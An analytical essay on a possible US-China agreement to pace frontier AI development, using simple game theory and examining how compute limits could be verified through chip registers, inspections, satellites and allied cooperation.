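Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan in Amodei's essay an attempt to curb China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But the essay tied pacing to tighter chip controls, so this reaction doesn't show how Beijing would respond to an offer without them.

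China may have a selfish reason to consider limits on frontier development. The Center for American Progress argues that an AI system that caused chaos across China would threaten the Communist Party's rule, and that the Party probably fears a rushed American model more than a Chinese one. If that is right, Beijing would like American companies to slow down, but it would still be tempted not to slow Chinese companies.

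### The choice as a game

A simple game shows when pacing makes sense. Each country either paces or races, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters. The first number in each cell is the American payoff.

| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose Washington thinks China will pace with probability *p*. Pacing is worth 4*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pacing is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or when *p* is at least two-thirds. China faces the same calculation. Both countries prefer mutual pacing to any other outcome, but both will race if each is only 60% sure that the other will pace.

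Now suppose racing alone is worth 5. If *p* is the probability that the other country holds back, the expected value of racing is 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. This is more than 4*p*, the expected value of holding back, for every possible *p*. Each country therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes the same comparison about AI companies.

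Which version is more accurate depends on what a country thinks it would win. Bessent has said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter", and anyone who believes this will see a very high payoff from racing alone, while someone who expects the winner to lose control of its own system will see a low one. The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that also accounts for the size of the gap between the two countries. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the newspaper, this stops when the laggard becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it runs short of chips. If so, sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing could do more to limit the pace of development than another export rule.

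Let *d* be the chance that a country racing in secret is caught early enough for the other to start racing too, in which case both get 2. Verification then lowers the secret racer's expected payoff against an honest rival from 5 to 5 − 3*d* and raises the honest country's from 0 to 2*d*. The table shows how confident each side must then be in the other before pacing is rational.

| Chance of catching a secret race in time | Confidence needed if racing alone pays 3 | Confidence needed if racing alone pays 5 |
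|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | Pacing is never rational |
| One-third | 50% | 100% |
| One-half | 40% | 67% |
| 80% | 18% | 22% |

Even imperfect checks therefore help a great deal. A 50% chance of detecting a violation turns the prisoner's dilemma back into a game in which two-thirds confidence that the other side will comply is enough for each side to comply too.

Penalties can make up for some missing detection. Without a penalty, a one-in-three chance of detection is enough to deter a country from cheating a partner it is certain will comply. If a country caught cheating also lost 3 through sanctions, a one-in-six chance would be enough. But a penalty does not help the honest country when the checks fail.

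Repeated checks also make a false accusation more likely. If each quarterly round had a 10% chance of wrongly accusing a country, the chance of at least one false accusation within a year would be 34%, and a single one might end the agreement.

The game also wrongly treats the countries as equals. If China expected mutual pacing to keep it behind permanently, it might value that outcome at only 2.5, and it would then do better to race even if it were sure the United States would pace. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accepts that China won't agree to permanent second place. He argues that Washington must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Such a threat lowers China's payoff from racing, but China must also believe that Washington would lift the pressure if China agreed.

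### Finding a large training run

Most verification ideas start from computing power, because large training runs need a lot of it. Suppose a treaty required both countries to declare any training run of 10²⁶ operations or more, and one country tried to hide such a run. A single chip delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 8,000 years to complete it, so finishing in 100 days would require about 29,000 chips. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, the chips would draw about 40 megawatts, as much as some 30,000 American homes.

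Inspectors would begin with the chips. Factories would record the serial number of every advanced chip they made, and owners would report whenever they sold, moved or scrapped one. Inspectors would then compare these records with the chips they found in data centres. The system's weakness is unregistered chips. By Epoch AI's central estimate, less than 5% of the computing power already smuggled into China would be enough for the hidden run. The register would also have to include chips from China's own factories.

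Satellites could help find undeclared sites. They can photograph new buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, and infrared sensors can detect waste heat. Electricity records would show a steady load of 40 megawatts, but many factories and ordinary data centres use that much, so these methods could only identify sites to inspect. They also can't show what the chips are doing. According to The New Indian Express, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

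Inspectors would have to visit a data centre to detect a hidden run there. If a country had declared 100 data centres and inspectors visited 20 at random each quarter, they would have a 20% chance each time of reaching the one site with a hidden run. This is less than the one-third needed for deterrence in the harder game, but slightly more than the one-sixth that is enough with a penalty. Visiting half the sites would raise the chance to 50%. All of this assumes that inspectors would recognize the run when they got there.

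Records of computing work could help inspectors verify limits on AI training. A developer regularly saves copies of a model during training, and could send inspectors a short digital fingerprint of each one. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the model but would make it practically impossible to swap in a different copy later. Inspectors would then choose a few stretches of the run at random and have the developer repeat them on trusted machines. If the results matched the fingerprints, apart from small differences between machines, the records of those stretches would be accurate. If 5% of all stretches were falsely recorded, checking 60 would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one. Repeating 1% of a run that used 29,000 chips for 100 days would take 290 chips for the same period. The method can't detect work on chips whose owner keeps no records.

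A security module on each AI chip could sign a log of how much work the chip had done, or stop the chip unless its owner regularly renewed a licence. It could also show roughly where the chip is. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a trusted server within two milliseconds must be less than 200 kilometres away. None of this would work on older chips without such a module, and a government holding the chips could try to tamper with them. Chinese officials, who reportedly already worry about hidden weaknesses in Nvidia's H200, would probably distrust any American chip that could be switched off from abroad.

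A large secret training run would need engineers, electricians and managers, any of whom might report it if they had a safe way to do so. Embedded evaluators would make reporting easier inside American companies. A Chinese engineer who reported a state project to foreign inspectors could be prosecuted for spying, so whistleblowing would probably reveal more about the United States than about China.

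Verification methods work best together. If three independent methods had a 30%, 40% and 50% chance of exposing a hidden training run, at least one would succeed 79% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5). Real methods aren't fully independent, because a government that hid a building from inspectors would also keep its chips off the register.

### What a limit on computing would miss

A fixed limit of 10²⁶ operations would become less effective each year. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year, then after two years a developer could match the example model with about 3,200 chips and less than five megawatts of power. With faster chips, the developer would need even fewer. The treaty's parties would have to lower the limit regularly, and each reduction would bring more universities and ordinary companies under inspection.

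A developer could also split the run across several sites. Ten sites with 2,900 chips each would draw four megawatts each, making each building much less conspicuous. The sites would have to exchange large amounts of data, which would slow training and create traffic that inspectors might notice.

Post-training is even harder to detect. If refining an existing model took 1% as much computation as the original training run, 290 chips could do it in 100 days. A company could then make a model noticeably better at hacking while staying far below the limit. It is similarly hard to detect the many small experiments through which AI systems might improve their successors, which is the danger that worries Amodei most.

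The New Indian Express mainly criticizes Amodei's plan for being hard to verify. Amodei models his proposed speed limit on the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. Satellites could check those caps by counting launchers, but nobody can measure an AI system's rate of self-improvement from outside. The newspaper prefers the example of the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them. A pacing agreement on the same principle would cover only the largest training runs.

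Limits could instead apply to what models can do, or the danger they pose, rather than how much computation they use, but these are also hard to measure. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which they would take extra care, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), but they have no common benchmark. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he prefers "pacing" to "pause".

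AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests capping the risk each company may run, as estimated by outside assessors. It notes that this would take longer to prepare and might be hard to carry out well. Its example rule would require each company to keep existential risk below 1% per month. A company that stayed just below that limit would run a risk of about 11% over a year, which few people would call safe. Two assessors' estimates could also easily differ by a factor of ten, and an American and a Chinese assessor would have political reasons to disagree.

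Computing limits are the more practical starting point for an agreement between rivals, because chips are physical objects that both sides can count. These limits would slow the largest projects and give other countries some warning, but a determined developer could still make steady progress below them.

### Verification as joint research

The two countries could work on tools for verifying limits before they agree on any limit. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compared four kinds of joint work: verification methods, shared protocols, shared infrastructure and model evaluations. They asked whether each would advance dangerous AI in general, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage. They judged that cooperating on verification methods and protocols would be easier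 than cooperating on the other two.

They reason that verification confirms a claim someone has already made. An evaluation may reveal that a model can do something its developer didn't know about, and the techniques that draw out such abilities can also improve a rival's models. Checking how much computation a training run used reveals neither the abilities nor the techniques. Protocols are also fairly safe, because they mostly record what both sides already know. One example would be a shared definition of an AI incident, which the incident channel still lacks.

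Verification research carries its own security risks. Designing a check for a chip may require detailed knowledge of the chip, and an inspector counting servers may also learn how the building is guarded. A partner could hide a flaw in jointly built tools and use it later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. They compare on-site checks to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries photograph one another's territory from the air, but only with certified cameras of limited resolution. An equivalent device in a data centre might measure total power use and network traffic without reading any of the data.

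The paper is an expert assessment, not an experiment, and doesn't try to measure the benefits of cooperation or settle which area is best. It describes the methods for checking computing use as still at an early stage.

There are Cold War precedents. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorized firing of a nuclear weapon, since an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, which helped them agree on how to check compliance with a treaty limiting such tests. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls for the same ambition with AI, and for many teams to build and test their own verification designs.

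An AI version could use just a few hundred chips in each country. Each side would declare a harmless training run and let the other's specialists try to confirm its size with instruments both sides had approved. In a second round, the host would secretly run extra computations on some of the chips, and the visitors would try to detect them. Both governments would learn the real value of *d* in the game above, which nobody knows now.

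Some researchers have already drafted treaties, including one that would go well beyond pacing and stop the development of AI systems far more capable than people until that development could proceed safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that capped the computation in any training run, tracked chips and checked how their owners used them. People could keep using today's safe applications. The coalition would introduce the controls in stages, starting by locating existing chips. It would also restrict dangerous research, which is probably the hardest part to verify because a new algorithm may exist only in a few people's heads and on their laptops.

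### Security objections

Critics of any agreement with China say that Beijing would negotiate in bad faith, that nobody could monitor or enforce the terms, and that the United States would weaken itself against its main rival. Amodei and his company, Anthropic, share part of this worry. In a paper on possible futures for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI. The company thinks democracies have a substantial lead in computing power but that Chinese laboratories are not far behind in model quality.

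A small lead makes slow verification dangerous. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are about half a year behind the frontier in hacking. If American companies stopped development and a Chinese company secretly continued at full speed for six months, it could catch up before anyone noticed. Limits on pace would slow American development rather than stop it, so catching up would take longer, but checks would still have to produce results within weeks.

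The American advantage in hardware would partly protect the United States if an agreement broke down. According to The Korea Times, the United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing power and China has roughly 15%, so American companies could resume development with about five times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals. China would want checks on the United States because the same advantage would let it break out of an agreement faster than China could.

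They also make it hard to choose a fair limit. An equal cap on the size of training runs would make the United States give up more of its advantage. If each country instead cut its frontier training by half, the ratio would stay at five to one, leaving China in the permanent second place that Salib expects it to refuse. Both countries might accept an equal cap that expires on a set date unless both renew it, because neither would be giving up its position permanently.

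Amodei answers the security objection by proposing to keep the chip controls during talks with China. The New Indian Express sees a tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. A bigger lead would make it safer for Washington to slow down, but the controls that protect that lead give Beijing less reason to cooperate. Fist and colleagues also want a larger American lead, partly for leverage in negotiations. Leverage works only if the United States is willing to trade some of it away, and neither Amodei nor most of the specialists on the US-China talks want to include chips in the negotiations.

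Verification also raises concerns about secrecy. American companies wouldn't want Chinese inspectors in the buildings where they train their best models, and the Pentagon would object if military work ran on the same machines. Inspectors from third countries would reduce this problem, as would instruments that measure only agreed quantities. The agreement would probably have to exempt some secret computing, up to a declared amount too small for a frontier training run.

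### What the allies would do

The two countries could hardly verify such an agreement without US allies. The most reliable count of new chips would come from the allied companies that make them. TSMC in Taiwan has records of how many AI processors it has produced, and SK Hynix and Samsung have records of how many memory stacks they have sold for use with those processors. If the two counts were inconsistent, inspectors would know that chips were missing. ASML's engineers could report which chip factories were running their machines. These records would cover American chips better than Chinese ones, so they might reassure Beijing about US compliance more than they would reassure Washington about Chinese compliance.

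Allies also host data centres. According to figures in The Korea Times, countries other than the United States and China hold about 10% of the world's AI computing power, two-thirds as much as China. An agreement that covered only American and Chinese territory would still allow a company from either country to rent 29,000 chips in Europe or the Gulf. To prevent this, host governments would have to require data centres to admit inspectors and to identify their large customers, which the American chip rule of November already requires in some cases.

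Their third role would be to supply the inspectors. The Institute for Progress recommends that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity for verification together, while Washington uses its dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. The institutes that already test models jointly have some of the necessary staff. But Beijing would have good reason to doubt inspectors who all came from US allies. The governments could draw up a list including people from Singapore, Brazil and other countries on good terms with both, and let each side reject a limited number of names.

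The Toda Peace Institute, a peace research organization, thinks no coalition of democracies can do this work. It would give a body with wider legitimacy, working alongside the United Nations, the power to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. It also wants the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks to have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. Such a body would be easier for China to accept but slower to create. A small inspectorate that both the United States and China trusted could begin sooner and admit other countries later.

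US allies would want something in return for accepting the limit. It would bind their own developers too, and their chipmakers would have to open sales records that they now guard from competitors. Governments that took on these burdens would reasonably expect to see the inspection results themselves instead of hearing about them from the United States. They would also need a say in the response to a violation, since any penalty that relied on withholding chips would need their cooperation.
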